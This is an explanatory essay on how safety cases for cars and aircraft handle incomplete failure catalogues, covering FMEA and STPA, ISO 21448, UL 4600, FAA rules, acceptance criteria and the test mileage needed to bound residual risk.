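# How safety is argued when the list of possible failures is known to be incomplete

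## Why no list of failures is complete, and what must be decided anyway

Before a new car or aircraft system goes into service, engineers list the ways it could fail or hurt someone, judge how likely and how serious each one is, and change the design until the risks look tolerable. The list is always incomplete, because roads, weather and other people produce situations that nobody on the team anticipated, and because a modern vehicle has more combinations of parts than anyone can work through. Somebody still has to decide whether the system may go into use, so safety standards in both industries call for an argument that covers the failures missing from the list as well as the ones on it. Developers of machine-learning systems now face the same problem.

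### One row of a worksheet

A common way to write such a list is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The US military developed it in 1949 and Ford later adapted it for cars, according to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018). An analyst goes through the parts of a system, asks how each could fail, traces causes and effects, ranks the results by risk and acts on the worst. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) describes the first step as identifying "all known or potential failure modes", and every later step depends on that list being complete.

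Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, published a worksheet of 21 rows for a forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes by itself if the driver does not react. Row 10 reads, lightly reworded:

| Column | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Component | Brake system |
| Function | Switch from manual to automatic braking |
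| Failure mode | Activation of the automatic brake fails |
| Cause | Software defect in handling events or queues |
| Effect | Improper brake activation, possible crash |
| Severity × occurrence × detectability | 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, out of a possible 125 |
| Measures | Functional tests, code review |

The paper explains these ratings for the row above, which has the same three numbers. The 5 means a crash is possible, the first 4 means the likelihood of failure is 10%, and the second 4 means current reviews and tests have only a 20–39% chance of catching the defect. The score of 80 is the joint highest in the table, so an engineer reading it knows to test this function thoroughly.

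The engineer learns nothing about rows that nobody wrote. The 80 comes only from the entries in row 10 and would be the same however many other rows the table had. The University of Illinois' *FMEA Worksheet* includes a blank template with columns for the item, the failure mode, its cause, its effects and the ratings, and nobody can fill in any of them without first identifying a failure mode.

Row 5 shows how a gap can arise. It covers wrong output from the radar or camera but lists only two causes, a software defect and a failed device. Low sun shining into a working camera is neither, yet it may cause the car to miss a pedestrian.

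Sulaman had already analysed the same system with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), and comparing the two analyses gives some idea of how much one search can miss. In STPA, the analyst takes each command that one part sends another and considers what happens if it is absent, wrong, mistimed or cut short. STPA found 22 hazards and the FMEA found 21, which together made 30 distinct hazards. By the paper's mapping table, 11 of the STPA hazards had no row in the FMEA worksheet. (A diagram in the same paper shows nine, apparently because two STPA hazards match two rows each.) Three of the 11 involve a false signal that makes the car brake unnecessarily, even though the paper's own explanation of FMEA uses false brake activation as an example of a failure mode.

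The FMEA also had eight rows with no STPA counterpart, and five of them, including row 10, had the top severity rating. Matching the two lists is partly a judgement call, since the STPA list includes a missing brake signal, which is close to row 10. Neither method identified human error as a hazard. The paper suggests that the system involves little human input, but the design relies on a driver who responds to a warning and can take over the braking partway through.

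One person applied each method to one simple system, so the counts are poor evidence about which method is better. But they are decent evidence that two careful searches, which took about the same time and used the same documents, each missed things the other found.

### Terms and standards

A *failure catalogue* is any list of the ways a system can fail or cause harm, and the 21 rows are an example. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. Engineers keep a *hazard log*, which records each identified hazard, its risk, its controls and whether it is closed. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safety measures are in place, including the risk from failures that nobody has listed. The *acceptance criterion* is the highest level of risk at which a system counts as acceptable. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated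 use in a stated environment.

Three documents matter most for how such arguments work when the catalogue is open.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, covers hazards that arise without any fault, when the specification leaves something out or the sensors and algorithms are not good enough. Carmakers and their suppliers use it for functions from emergency braking to full automation. The first edition, published in June 2022, is still current, though ISO began drafting its successor in July 2026.

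UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, covers how developers of vehicles that drive without human supervision should build a safety case and how assessors should evaluate it. The current edition, the third, is from March 2023, and its scope statement calls the standard's checklists "non-exhaustive".

To get the design of a transport category airplane, such as an airliner, certified in the US, a manufacturer must satisfy rule 25.1309 of the airworthiness code, which covers the airplane's equipment and systems. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2024) issued the current text in August 2024, and three days later it issued *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024), which explains how to comply.

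The standards differ even on what a hazard is. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares their definitions. ISO 26262, the older car standard, ties hazards to malfunctioning behaviour, while ISO 21448 ties them to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, whether or not anything has malfunctioned. The car with the sun in its camera therefore clearly belongs in a catalogue written to the newer standard.

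### Completeness and sufficiency

Two claims about a failure catalogue are easy to confuse. A *completeness claim* asserts that the list contains every hazard. A *sufficiency claim* asserts that whatever the list leaves out adds acceptably little risk. It helps to split the residual risk in two:

total residual risk = risk left from listed hazards + risk from unlisted hazards

Completeness means the last term is zero, whereas sufficiency only requires it to be below some limit. One new hazard refutes a claim of completeness, but a claim of sufficiency still holds if the hazard is rare or mild enough. A list can also contain 99% of all hazards and still be insufficient if the missing 1% occur every week.

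The number of hazards missing from the list is a bad guide to the risk they pose. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 10,000 hazards remain unlisted and that a car meets each of them once in ten billion miles. Each hazard is negligible alone, but together they produce a hazardous event every million miles, and finding and fixing a hundred of them lowers that rate by only 1%. Koopman and Widen call such a distribution heavy-tailed and think it may describe public roads.

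Common practice in the car industry ignores this distinction. As Koopman and Widen describe it, engineers identify hazards, work on each until its own risk is reasonable, and regard the system as safe once every hazard passes. That conclusion follows only if the listed risks are still acceptable when added together and the unlisted ones are small, and nothing in the hazard worksheet supports either premise.

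### Why the list stays open

The most obvious reason is the environment. Koopman and Widen collect incidents with robotaxis. In one, a robotaxi following an articulated bus tracked the front half, ignored the rear half and drove into it. Others dragged downed power lines along a street or got stuck in wet concrete. An analyst could have listed any of these, and they look obvious afterwards, but it is hard to see what procedure would have produced all of them beforehand. The 2018 study of an unmanned protective vehicle had the same problem with FMEA, because it was difficult to find "a complete or at least representative set of scenes" in which to examine the effects of a failure.

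Designers can narrow the problem by defining an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. This helps less than it seems to, because conditions can change unexpectedly, as when a cloudburst arrives on a day with a sunny forecast. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, asks who or what responds when the environment is no longer as stated and there is no driver.

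Parts also interact, but FMEA generally covers one cause at a time. The work grows quickly when combinations are included, since 21 rows give 210 pairs and 1,330 triples, even without considering order or timing. Some of the relevant parts are outside the vehicle. In San Francisco, a line of robotaxis stopped, apparently because a concert elsewhere had overloaded the mobile phone network. People in aviation have worried about interactions for decades. According to FAA guidance, an advisory group warned in 1998 that methods suited to conventional systems might not adequately cover highly integrated, software-heavy ones.

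The system and the world around it also change after release. A software update can add failure modes that did not exist when the list was written, so under UL 4600 the safety case should cover the initial vehicle "and each software update" (UL, 2023). New road layouts, kinds of vehicle and laws can also add failure modes to a car whose software has not changed.

Finally, no test shows that a list of failures is complete. In the STPA study, the analyst systematically considered all 84 combinations of 14 commands and six ways a command can go wrong, and Sulaman and colleagues report confidence in an almost complete result on that basis. But the grid covered only the commands in the diagram it was built from, and the FMEA still had eight rows that the mapping could not match to anything in the grid. A long search that finds nothing new is weaker evidence than it seems, because the remaining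 hazards may be rare or the searchers may keep looking in the same places.

### The argument used in place of completeness

A developer can instead argue that the known hazards are under control, that the unknown ones add little risk, and that new ones will be found and fixed in time. The contents list of ISO 21448 follows roughly this order, with one clause on known scenarios, another on unknown scenarios and a later one on the operation phase.

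Control of known hazards is the most familiar part, and the hazard log contains the evidence for it. Each entry needs a control, a test result showing that the control works, and an estimate of the remaining risk. Row 10 falls short because it lists functional tests and a code review but gives no score after the tests to compare with the 80. The score is also not strictly a measure of risk, since it multiplies ratings on three scales. In the same worksheet, an attacker posing as a measurement device scores only 15 despite the top severity rating, and the paper calls that score misleading. Someone also has to add up the remaining risks. According to Koopman and Widen, UL 4600 highly recommends this, while ISO 26262 does not explicitly require it.

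Evidence about the unknown hazards has to come from outside the catalogue. One source is many miles or hours of operation in conditions that resemble real use, with a record of how often something new appeared. ISO 21448 organises this work by sorting scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Another source is a design that limits harm whatever the cause. Aviation relies heavily on this approach. It starts from *failure conditions*, which are effects on the aircraft and the people in it, and does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophic one. The FAA guidance also acknowledges that the list is incomplete by recommending safety margins for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions".

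How strong this evidence must be at release is disputed. Koopman and Widen object that ISO 21448 depends on developers finding and dealing with enough scenarios beforehand, which may not be feasible if the hazards are heavy-tailed. They prefer UL 4600 on this point because it lets a developer expect acceptable risk at launch while admitting that the expectation is quite uncertain. Safety then depends much more on what happens after launch.

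To show that it will catch new hazards in time, a developer needs evidence that its monitoring can detect events outside the catalogue, that people have the authority to restrict or stop the fleet, and that repairs arrive quickly. UL 4600 links monitoring to the safety case through *safety performance indicators*, which are measured quantities with thresholds. Crossing a threshold shows that a claim in the safety case is false. A developer can miss hazards by measuring the wrong quantities. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency work. Many involved no collision, and no one definitively showed that any had injured a person, so a developer who counted only crashes would have missed most of the pattern.

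Whether a hazard is repaired "in time" also depends on the size of the fleet. Take the invented rate of one event per million miles from all unlisted hazards together, and suppose a single hazard causes all of them. A thousand cars driving 100 miles a day would meet it about every ten days, or nine times during a 90-day repair. A hundred thousand cars would meet it 900 times in the same period. If the events are blocked lanes, either number may be tolerable. If one event can kill many people, fast repair does not help with the first occurrence, and the developer needs good evidence about the unknown hazards before release.

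## ISO 21448: reducing the unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO 21448 sets out how a carmaker can gather that evidence before release. Its unit of analysis is the *scenario*, a sequence of road scenes and the events that connect them. A scenario is hazardous if it makes the car behave hazardously, so low sun can be hazardous for one car and harmless for another with a better camera.

### The four areas

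The names below for the standard's four areas come from *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025). The tasks come from ISO's 2019 forerunner to the standard and from the 2022 edition as reported in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024).

| Area | Scenarios | Task for the developer |
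| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Keep or enlarge this area |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Evaluate the risk, then improve or restrict the function until the risk is acceptable |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Search and test until the risk meets the acceptance criterion; move every scenario found into Area 2 |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | None |

A car may brake for a drinks can rolling across the road because its radar misclassifies the can as an obstacle. Until someone identifies this scenario, it belongs to Area 3, which contains unknown hazardous scenarios. It moves to Area 2, for known hazardous scenarios, when a test driver sees the car brake for the can. It moves to Area 1, for known scenarios that are not hazardous, when engineers change the system to ignore cans.

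The 2019 text treated the number of scenarios as a guide to the risk. It had developers argue that Areas 2 and 3 were "sufficiently small" and that the remaining risk was therefore acceptable. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the 2022 edition corrects this by noting that an area's size represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk.

### From specification to field monitoring

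Clauses 5 to 13 set out the process. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises it step by step, and an annex to ISO's 2019 text applies most of the same steps to an automatic emergency brake. The table combines the summary and the example.

| Clause | Task | Emergency brake example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5. Specification and design | Describe the function, its limits and the countermeasures | A radar measures the distance to the obstacle ahead, and the car brakes if a collision looks imminent |
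| 6. Hazards | Identify hazardous behaviour and set acceptance criteria | The car brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it |
| 7. Triggering conditions | Look for conditions that set off the behaviour | Manhole covers, tunnels and drinks cans return misleading echoes |
| 8. Modification | Improve or restrict the function, then go back to clause 5 | Limit how hard or how long the car brakes |
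| 9. Test strategy | Choose test methods and validation targets | Define tests for known and unknown scenarios |
| 10. Known scenarios | Test the scenarios on the list | Test track, simulation and long drives |
| 11. Unknown scenarios | Show that the risk from unlisted scenarios is acceptable | A long drive that represents the target market |
| 12. Release | Review the evidence and recommend for or against release | Targets met, remaining risk accepted |
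| 13. Operation | Monitor the function in the field | (No example; ISO added this clause in 2022) |

Under clause 6, a developer can drop a hazardous behaviour from the list if each hazard it might cause is generally controllable or harmless. False braking stays on the list because a driver following closely may be unable to stop.

Under clause 7, analysts start from known sensor weaknesses and look for situations that would expose them. They also start from weather, roads and misuse and look for weaknesses. The system passes if its risk is below the acceptance criterion and no known scenario puts particular road users at unreasonable risk. ISO illustrates the second condition with a particular structure that always makes the car brake too hard. The structure might barely affect the fleet's overall figures, but someone who commutes past it would have the problem every day.

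In the annex's result for clause 10, the engineers have eliminated every known cause of false braking except a moving drinks can. They accept that one because they assume a can rarely moves in front of a car, though the annex gives no figure for "rarely". A scenario can therefore stay in Area 2 at release.

The 2019 text gave three outcomes for release: acceptance, conditional acceptance and rejection. Conditional acceptance was for a system that had shown potentially hazardous behaviour in testing but whose developer had evidence that the risk was still reasonable. It came with a date by which to establish this. The developer must also define the field monitoring process before release.

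### How much remaining risk to accept

Everything after clause 6 depends on the acceptance criterion. Betschinske and colleagues list four rationales that ISO offers for choosing one. The figures in the examples below are invented.

Under the **as low as reasonably practicable** principle, the developer weighs the remaining risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it further. If a heated radar cover costs €5 per car and would prevent a third of all false braking in snow, leaving it out would be hard to justify. The developer might reasonably leave out a €4,000 sensor that prevents another 1%. ISO recommended this approach particularly for new technology, where no established good practice exists.

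A new system's risk must not be significantly higher than that of comparable systems already in use. The 2019 text allows a higher risk from one hazard if lower risks elsewhere compensate, so a new emergency brake could pass if it caused slightly more false stops than the previous model but missed far fewer pedestrians.

A **positive risk balance** requires the system to prevent more harm than it causes. Betschinske and colleagues interpret an emergency braking example in the 2022 edition this way, although ISO does not name the rationale. In the example, false braking must be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. If a country's drivers cover 600 billion km a year and have 300,000 rear-end collisions, the limit is one false braking event per 2 million km. This limit is too strict because most false braking causes no crash, but also too lenient because emergency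 braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision.

Under **minimum endogenous mortality**, the developer takes the lowest natural death rate of any age group and requires the new technology to add no more than a small fraction of that rate. If the rate is 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year and the developer may add a twentieth, the limit is 1 death per 100,000 people a year. For someone who travels 10,000 km a year in the car, this equals one death per billion km.

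These rationales can lead to different conclusions about the same car. A brake that outperforms the previous model still fails the first test if its maker left out the €5 cover. The scope of the criterion also matters. Betschinske and colleagues repeat the whole derivation for each hazardous behaviour, so somebody still has to add up the results. The 2019 text partly avoids this by suggesting that developers compare the overall risk with that of existing systems. A similar problem arises between clauses 10 and 11, because a developer who uses the entire allowance on known scenarios has nothing left for the unknown ones.

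### What happens in clause 11

Clause 11 requires the developer to address scenarios that nobody has identified. The inputs in the 2019 text are the test strategy, the results for known scenarios, the specifications of the sensors, algorithms and actuators, the position of the sensors on the vehicle, the validation targets and the analysis of triggering conditions. The table of contents of the 2022 edition lists validation results for unknown hazardous scenarios and an evaluation of the residual risk as its work products (ISO, 2022). The evaluation must show, with sufficient confidence, that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria. The tests as a whole must also represent the range of possible scenarios.

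To get there, a developer can choose from a menu. It had 12 methods in 2019 and has 16 in the current edition, by the count of Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (SOTIF is short for "safety of the intended functionality"). Some of them work like this:

- *Randomised inputs.* Engineers feed the system data that it should not normally receive, such as flipped or altered camera images, or ghost targets that imitate stray radar reflections, and watch what it does.
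- *Varying a scenario.* Engineers take a known situation and change its parameters systematically or at random. For a pedestrian crossing a city street, they might vary the speeds of the car and the pedestrian.
- *Corner cases and misuse.* Testers try rare conditions and foreseeable mistakes, such as a driver switching on a motorway function in town.
- *Long-term and fleet tests.* Test vehicles drive long distances on routes that resemble real use, and the team records any hazardous behaviour.
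- *Comparison with existing systems.* The developer reuses evidence from an earlier product, after justifying why it still applies.

These methods produce two quite different kinds of evidence. Randomised inputs may expose ten weaknesses in an afternoon, but nobody learns from them how often a customer will run into any of the ten. A fleet test can give a rate, though it may take months to find anything. For clause 11 the developer ultimately needs a rate, or at least an upper limit on one. That is why ISO wanted a justification for the length of each test and for the mix of conditions in it. (For highly automated cars, the validation target derived from the acceptance criterion can require an impractical amount of driving.)

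The mix of test scenarios is difficult to get right. In one example in the 2019 text, developers test an image recognition algorithm in simulation. The tests are meant to include many difficult scenarios and also reflect how common each is in traffic, but these aims conflict. If a tenth of the simulated hours are in fog but only a hundredth of real driving is, the raw failure rate is misleading and developers have to reweight it.

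Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 articles on ways to generate scenarios. Methods that use optimisation to search for hazardous scenarios are good at finding them for a particular car, but can get stuck near the first one they find. Methods that systematically combine building blocks cover a wider range of scenarios but don't target hazardous ones. None of the automated approaches included every element that the reviewers thought was probably relevant to real roads. Missing elements included gravel, yellow lane markings, a broken traffic light bulb, motorbikes and snow. I think these are ordinary, and a method that omits one of them cannot be used to test how the car responds to it.

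### The German Aerospace Center's critique

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), by Putze, Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, examines whether a developer could build a numerical safety argument on ISO 21448. The question had legal weight because German approval rules accept compliance with the standard as proof of a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

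One analysis of ISO 21448 found that its central definitions are circular. The standard ties hazards to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle but never defines hazardous behaviour. Its diagrams show a triggering condition setting off hazardous behaviour, which can then lead to a hazard, but the definition of a triggering condition refers back to hazardous behaviour.

The definition of a hazard can affect how people sort scenarios. In an example from Putze and colleagues, ice lies on the roof of a truck, and the car behind cannot detect it well and keeps its usual distance. They count the failure to drop back as hazardous behaviour even before any ice falls. ISO's own examples treat collisions as hazards, so a team following them could log the same drive as uneventful. Putze and colleagues propose defining a hazard as any potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can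 lead to a hazard.

Putze and colleagues also complain that the standard contains few binding requirements. The word "shall" appears only in the objectives at the start of each clause, and these are abstract. They contrast this with ISO 26262, UL 4600 and the aerospace standards, which are much more specific. The 2019 text was explicit that only the objectives were binding and that a developer could claim compliance by listing them and arguing that the project had met them.

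Finally, nothing in clauses 6, 7 or 9 obliges a developer to quantify risk. Clause 6 reduces severity and controllability to yes-or-no questions and leaves out exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could hurt someone. ISO 26262 grades all three, and Putze and colleagues think the newer standard can be seen as a step backwards, made without a stated reason. (They also find errors in how an annex breaks an acceptance criterion down into probabilities.)

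Clause 11 demands "sufficient confidence". Reichenbächer and colleagues report that developers must use statistics-based testing to prove that the risk from unknown scenarios is low, but the standard's sentence about this is in clause 4, which Betschinske and colleagues leave out of their count of normative clauses. ISO's definition of an acceptance criterion also allows qualitative criteria, and a developer who chooses one has no number to test statistically.

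There is a reasonable case for this freedom. The standard covers systems ranging from simple emergency braking to driverless cars, and one set of numbers would not suit them all. Some sensible criteria don't involve accident rates. ISO suggests, for instance, that a lane-keeping system's unwanted tug on the steering might be acceptable if it disturbs the car no more than a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to handle. Mandatory figures for a new technology might also be guesses, which are easy to mistake for measurements when stated precisely. An open list of methods lets developers adopt a better test without waiting years for a new edition.

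These points mostly support freedom in choosing methods and criteria for known hazards, and are less persuasive for clause 11. An engineer can compare a known steering tug with a gust of wind, but cannot make that comparison for a behaviour nobody has seen. Without some limit on how often unknown hazardous scenarios occur, it is unclear what "sufficient confidence" refers to.

ISO 21448 is being revised. DIN's *Road vehicles* project page gives a start date of 14 October 2025, and the scope in ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue* is the same as in 2022. No draft text is public, so it is too early to say whether clause 11 or the circular definitions will change.

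### Has the unknown area shrunk?

When testers find a hazardous scenario in Area 3, it moves to the failure catalogue. Testers can easily count the scenarios they find, but nobody knows how many Area 3 contained to begin with. Birkemeyer and colleagues point out that the standard provides no metric for the size of the hazardous set. It also provides no objective way to separate known scenarios from unknown ones, and a manufacturer and a test body may each have their own database of known scenarios.

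A long catalogue is also easy to produce. Birkemeyer and colleagues give the example of a car driving through a city at 20–60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2–6 km/h. Counting only whole-number speeds gives 205 concrete scenarios, while counting in steps of 0.1 km/h gives 16,441. The second catalogue is about 80 times as long, but it may contain no new way for the car to fail.

Better evidence comes from driving that played no part in building the catalogue. Suppose 100,000 km of new, representative driving turns up eight hazardous scenarios that the team had not listed. The team then adds 5,000 simulated scenarios to its catalogue, fixes the problems they reveal and drives another 100,000 km. If seven unlisted hazardous scenarios turn up, the catalogue has grown a lot, but there is little sign that the remaining unknown scenarios pose less risk. If only one turns up, the risk from unknown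 scenarios has probably fallen.

That comparison works only if both drives have a similar mix of roads and weather and the team applies the same rules for what counts as new and hazardous. Otherwise, an easier route could explain the drop. The second drive must also use the software that customers will get, because a fix can create hazards in situations the car used to handle well. Even if only one scenario remains, it could be the deadly one, so the team also has to look at severity.

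Engineers can also reduce the risk from Area 3 without discovering new scenarios. In ISO's emergency braking example, the limit on braking makes the car brake less hard in a false alarm, whether the trigger is a manhole cover, a can or something nobody has thought of. Engineers can test this directly by feeding the system false obstacles and measuring how hard the car brakes. But the same limit may weaken the car's response to a real obstacle.

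## Bounding the harm from unlisted failures by test mileage

A developer can put an upper limit on the risk from unlisted hazards without finding any of them. The team drives the car in conditions that match real use and counts harmful events. If the car brakes unnecessarily, the team counts the event whether the trigger was a manhole cover that engineers had listed or a reflection that nobody had thought of. Since the total includes events from unlisted causes, an upper limit on the total is also an upper limit on those events.

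Test mileage can bound only the kind of harm that the team counts. A count of false braking, for example, gives no information about missed pedestrians.

### The required distance

The usual calculation assumes a Poisson process, in which events happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the rate is R per km, the chance of driving d km without an event is e^(−Rd). Let A be the highest acceptable rate. A car exactly at that rate passes an event-free test with probability e^(−Ad), and a worse car passes less often. The developer picks α, the largest tolerable chance of passing a car that is too dangerous, and sets e^(−Ad) equal to it. Solving for d gives the validation target:

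d = −ln(α) / A

Betschinske and colleagues explain that an annex to ISO 21448 uses this formula. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so the team has to drive about three times the acceptable average distance between events.

For the earlier limit of one false braking event per 2 million km, the team needs to drive about 6 million km with no event. If the plan allows one event, the condition becomes e^(−Ad)(1 + Ad) = 0.05, which gives Ad = 4.74, or about 9.5 million km.

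The longer test may still be the better choice, because the shorter one fails many good cars:

| True rate of false braking | Chance of passing 6 million km with no event | Chance of passing 9.5 million km with at most one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the limit | 5% | 5% |
| Half the limit | 22% | 31% |
| A tenth of the limit | 74% | 92% |

The team has to choose its rule before it starts. If it plans for 6 million km but would extend the test to 9.5 million km after seeing one event, so as to pass under the rule that allows one, a car exactly at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

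ISO 21448 does not set a minimum confidence level, and its own example uses 67%. At that level the team needs to drive 2.2 million km, while 99% requires 9.2 million km, about 4.2 times as far. (Betschinske and colleagues give a factor of 4.6, which does not fit their formula.) The confidence level describes how rarely a car that is too dangerous would pass the test, not the probability that the car is safe. If most of the cars that enter the test are too dangerous, many of those that pass will be too.

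### From injuries to braking events

Most false braking hurts nobody, so a limit on injuries allows a higher rate of false braking. The annex to ISO 21448 connects the two by breaking the acceptable rate of harm into four factors:

A_H = R_HB × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)

Here A_H is the acceptable rate of harm and R_HB is the corresponding rate of hazardous behaviour. The other factors are the probabilities that somebody is exposed when the behaviour occurs, that the people involved cannot control the situation, and that the outcome is severe enough to count.

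In an invented example, a developer accepts one injury from false braking per 200 million km. Another car is close behind in a fifth of false braking events, its driver fails to avoid a collision in a tenth of those, and a quarter of the collisions injure someone. One false braking event in 200 then causes an injury, so the developer can accept one such event per million km. Testing this limit requires 3 million km without false braking, whereas a test that counts injuries requires 600 million km without an injury.

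The saving depends entirely on the three fractions, and Betschinske and colleagues point out that the calculation includes no confidence levels for them. If half of the collisions injure someone, a car at the permitted rate injures twice as many people as the developer meant to accept. The 3 million km of driving probably wouldn't reveal this.

Putze and colleagues object that harm usually has more than one cause, while the formula has room for only one. In their example of a truck with ice on its roof, two chains of events can end with ice hitting the car behind:

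| | First chain | Second chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triggering condition | Ice lies on the truck | Ice falls from the truck |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car keeps its usual distance | The car makes a badly judged evasive manoeuvre |
| Hazardous event | Ice falls while the car is too close | Another vehicle is in the next lane |
| Harm | The ice hits the car and injures people | The car breaks off the manoeuvre to avoid the other vehicle, and the ice hits it |

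Suppose the limit is ten such injuries per billion km, and the chains cause eight and seven. A developer who checks each chain against the limit passes both, although the car causes 15 injuries per billion km. Putze and colleagues therefore add the chains up:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(H|E,B,T)

H is the harm, and the sum runs over every known combination of triggering condition T, hazardous behaviour B and hazardous event E. The sign is "≤" because the sum counts an injury twice if two combinations lead to it at the same time.

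The correction brings back the problem of the incomplete list because, as Putze and colleagues state, the bound assumes that harm arises only from identified combinations. If the car can also mistake a sliding sheet of ice for spray and drive into it, and nobody has listed this, the sum leaves it out and the true risk may be higher than the "upper bound".

Even the listed terms are hard to estimate. The annex treats their probabilities as known from field data, but they can depend on the car being tested, since a car that uses motorways more will follow more trucks. *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, 2023) compares three sources of data for the ice example. Test tracks and simulation can show how the car behaves once there is ice on the truck, but neither they nor traffic data can supply the first factor, which is how often trucks carry ice.

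A developer therefore has to choose between a test that needs less driving and one that covers more unlisted causes. A count of injuries covers every cause of injury, whatever the car did wrong. A count of false braking covers every trigger of false braking but no other behaviour. A sum over chains may need very little driving, but it covers only what is already in the catalogue.

### When the count is misleading

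The formula assumes that the events are independent, their rate is constant, the test driving represents future use, and the system does not change.

Events may cluster in time. If a new type of road sign makes every passing car brake, a fleet may have ten false stops in one week and none for months before or after. A test is then more likely to miss them all than the formula implies, because the formula assumes that events are independent. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, consider independence a tolerable approximation if mishaps are rare.

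Unrepresentative test driving can cause much larger errors. If a car brakes falsely only in snow, a summer test will record no false braking, however long it lasts. Bishop and colleagues warn against predicting winter performance from summer driving, and note that a single test vehicle cannot sample all the regions where a large fleet will operate. The failure rate can vary with weather or place without biasing the estimate, as long as the test has the same mix of conditions as customers' driving.

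The last assumption holds only if the team uses the same software throughout the test and then sells that software. If a developer fixes a fault halfway through, the result is two short tests of different systems rather than one long test.

Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, accepts that these assumptions are normally wrong. In a message quoted by Chambers (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, he argues that the calculation is still useful. If a record is too short to support a claim even when every mile counts as relevant, the claim is overoptimistic.

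### The cost of showing very low rates

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published the best-known application to cars in 2016. American drivers have roughly one fatality per 100 million miles. According to Bishop and colleagues, the RAND analysis found that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than this average. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

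RAND also calculated that measuring the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same 100 cars. In the exchange that Chambers quotes, the software researcher Derek Jones calls the 400-year figure "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but Strigini replies that RAND asked what a developer can show before mass operation. Jones's calculation assumes that 100,000 cars are allowed on the road before anyone has shown that they are safe enough.

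Aviation requires even more testing, because the usual target is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the formula, showing this at 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need a thousand years to fly that many.

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that nobody can establish such a rate for software before certification, as did Bev Littlewood and Strigini in a separate paper. As Bishop and colleagues summarise the argument, there are two ways to try. A developer could show that the software contains no faults, but nobody could do this convincingly for complex software. Or the developer could accept that faults may be present and show by testing that they rarely cause a catastrophe, but this takes an impractical amount of operation.

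Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian reasoning to ask how much a period of safe operation should change what an assessor already believes. They found that for an aircraft that has to meet the one-in-a-billion target, safe operation before certification adds almost nothing to the assessor's confidence.

Suppose an assessor starts out treating all failure rates as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is t / (t + s). Ten thousand hours without a failure therefore give an even chance of ten thousand more, but only about a 0.001% chance of a billion more. An assessor who is confident about the billion hours must have got almost all of that confidence from other evidence, such as the design or the way the software was written. Littlewood and Strigini did not think the other evidence people offered made such claims plausible.

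Adding a safety monitor, an independent subsystem that watches for danger and stops the car, may make the car much safer. But Bishop and colleagues argue that it takes just as much test mileage to show that the car is safe, because nobody can estimate how well a monitor works separately from the particular car it monitors. The monitor may miss the same situations that the main system gets wrong.

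I think the impossibility argument is sound when very low rates must be shown before release, using mainly evidence from operation. It does not apply to the false braking example, where driving 6 million km is expensive but feasible.

### Counting what the developer already knows

Kalra and Paddock's calculation counts only miles driven as evidence of safety. In practice, cars go through design reviews, simulation and track tests before they reach the road, and these give some reason to expect them to be safe. *Conservative Bayesian inference* includes such reasons without overstating what the assessor knows. The assessor states one or two beliefs about the failure rate and assumes the worst about everything else.

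In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor is already 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than the human average, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as the average. That prior confidence reduces the fatality-free miles required from 275 million to 69 million.

This figure comes from the worst case, in which the remaining 10% of belief falls on a car only just worse than average, the hardest kind of bad car to detect. The odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of the good car and have to reach 19 to 1, so the clean record must be 2.1 times as likely with the good car as with the bad one. After n miles this ratio is e^(1.08 × 10⁻⁸ × n), which reaches 2.1 at 69 million miles.

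The result depends heavily on the initial belief. With 50% confidence instead of 90%, the same calculation gives 273 million miles, which removes almost all of the saving. A belief that the car is a hundred times safer than average is also partly a belief about failures that nobody has listed, so an assessor who bases it on a thorough hazard log has assumed much of what the test driving was supposed to show.

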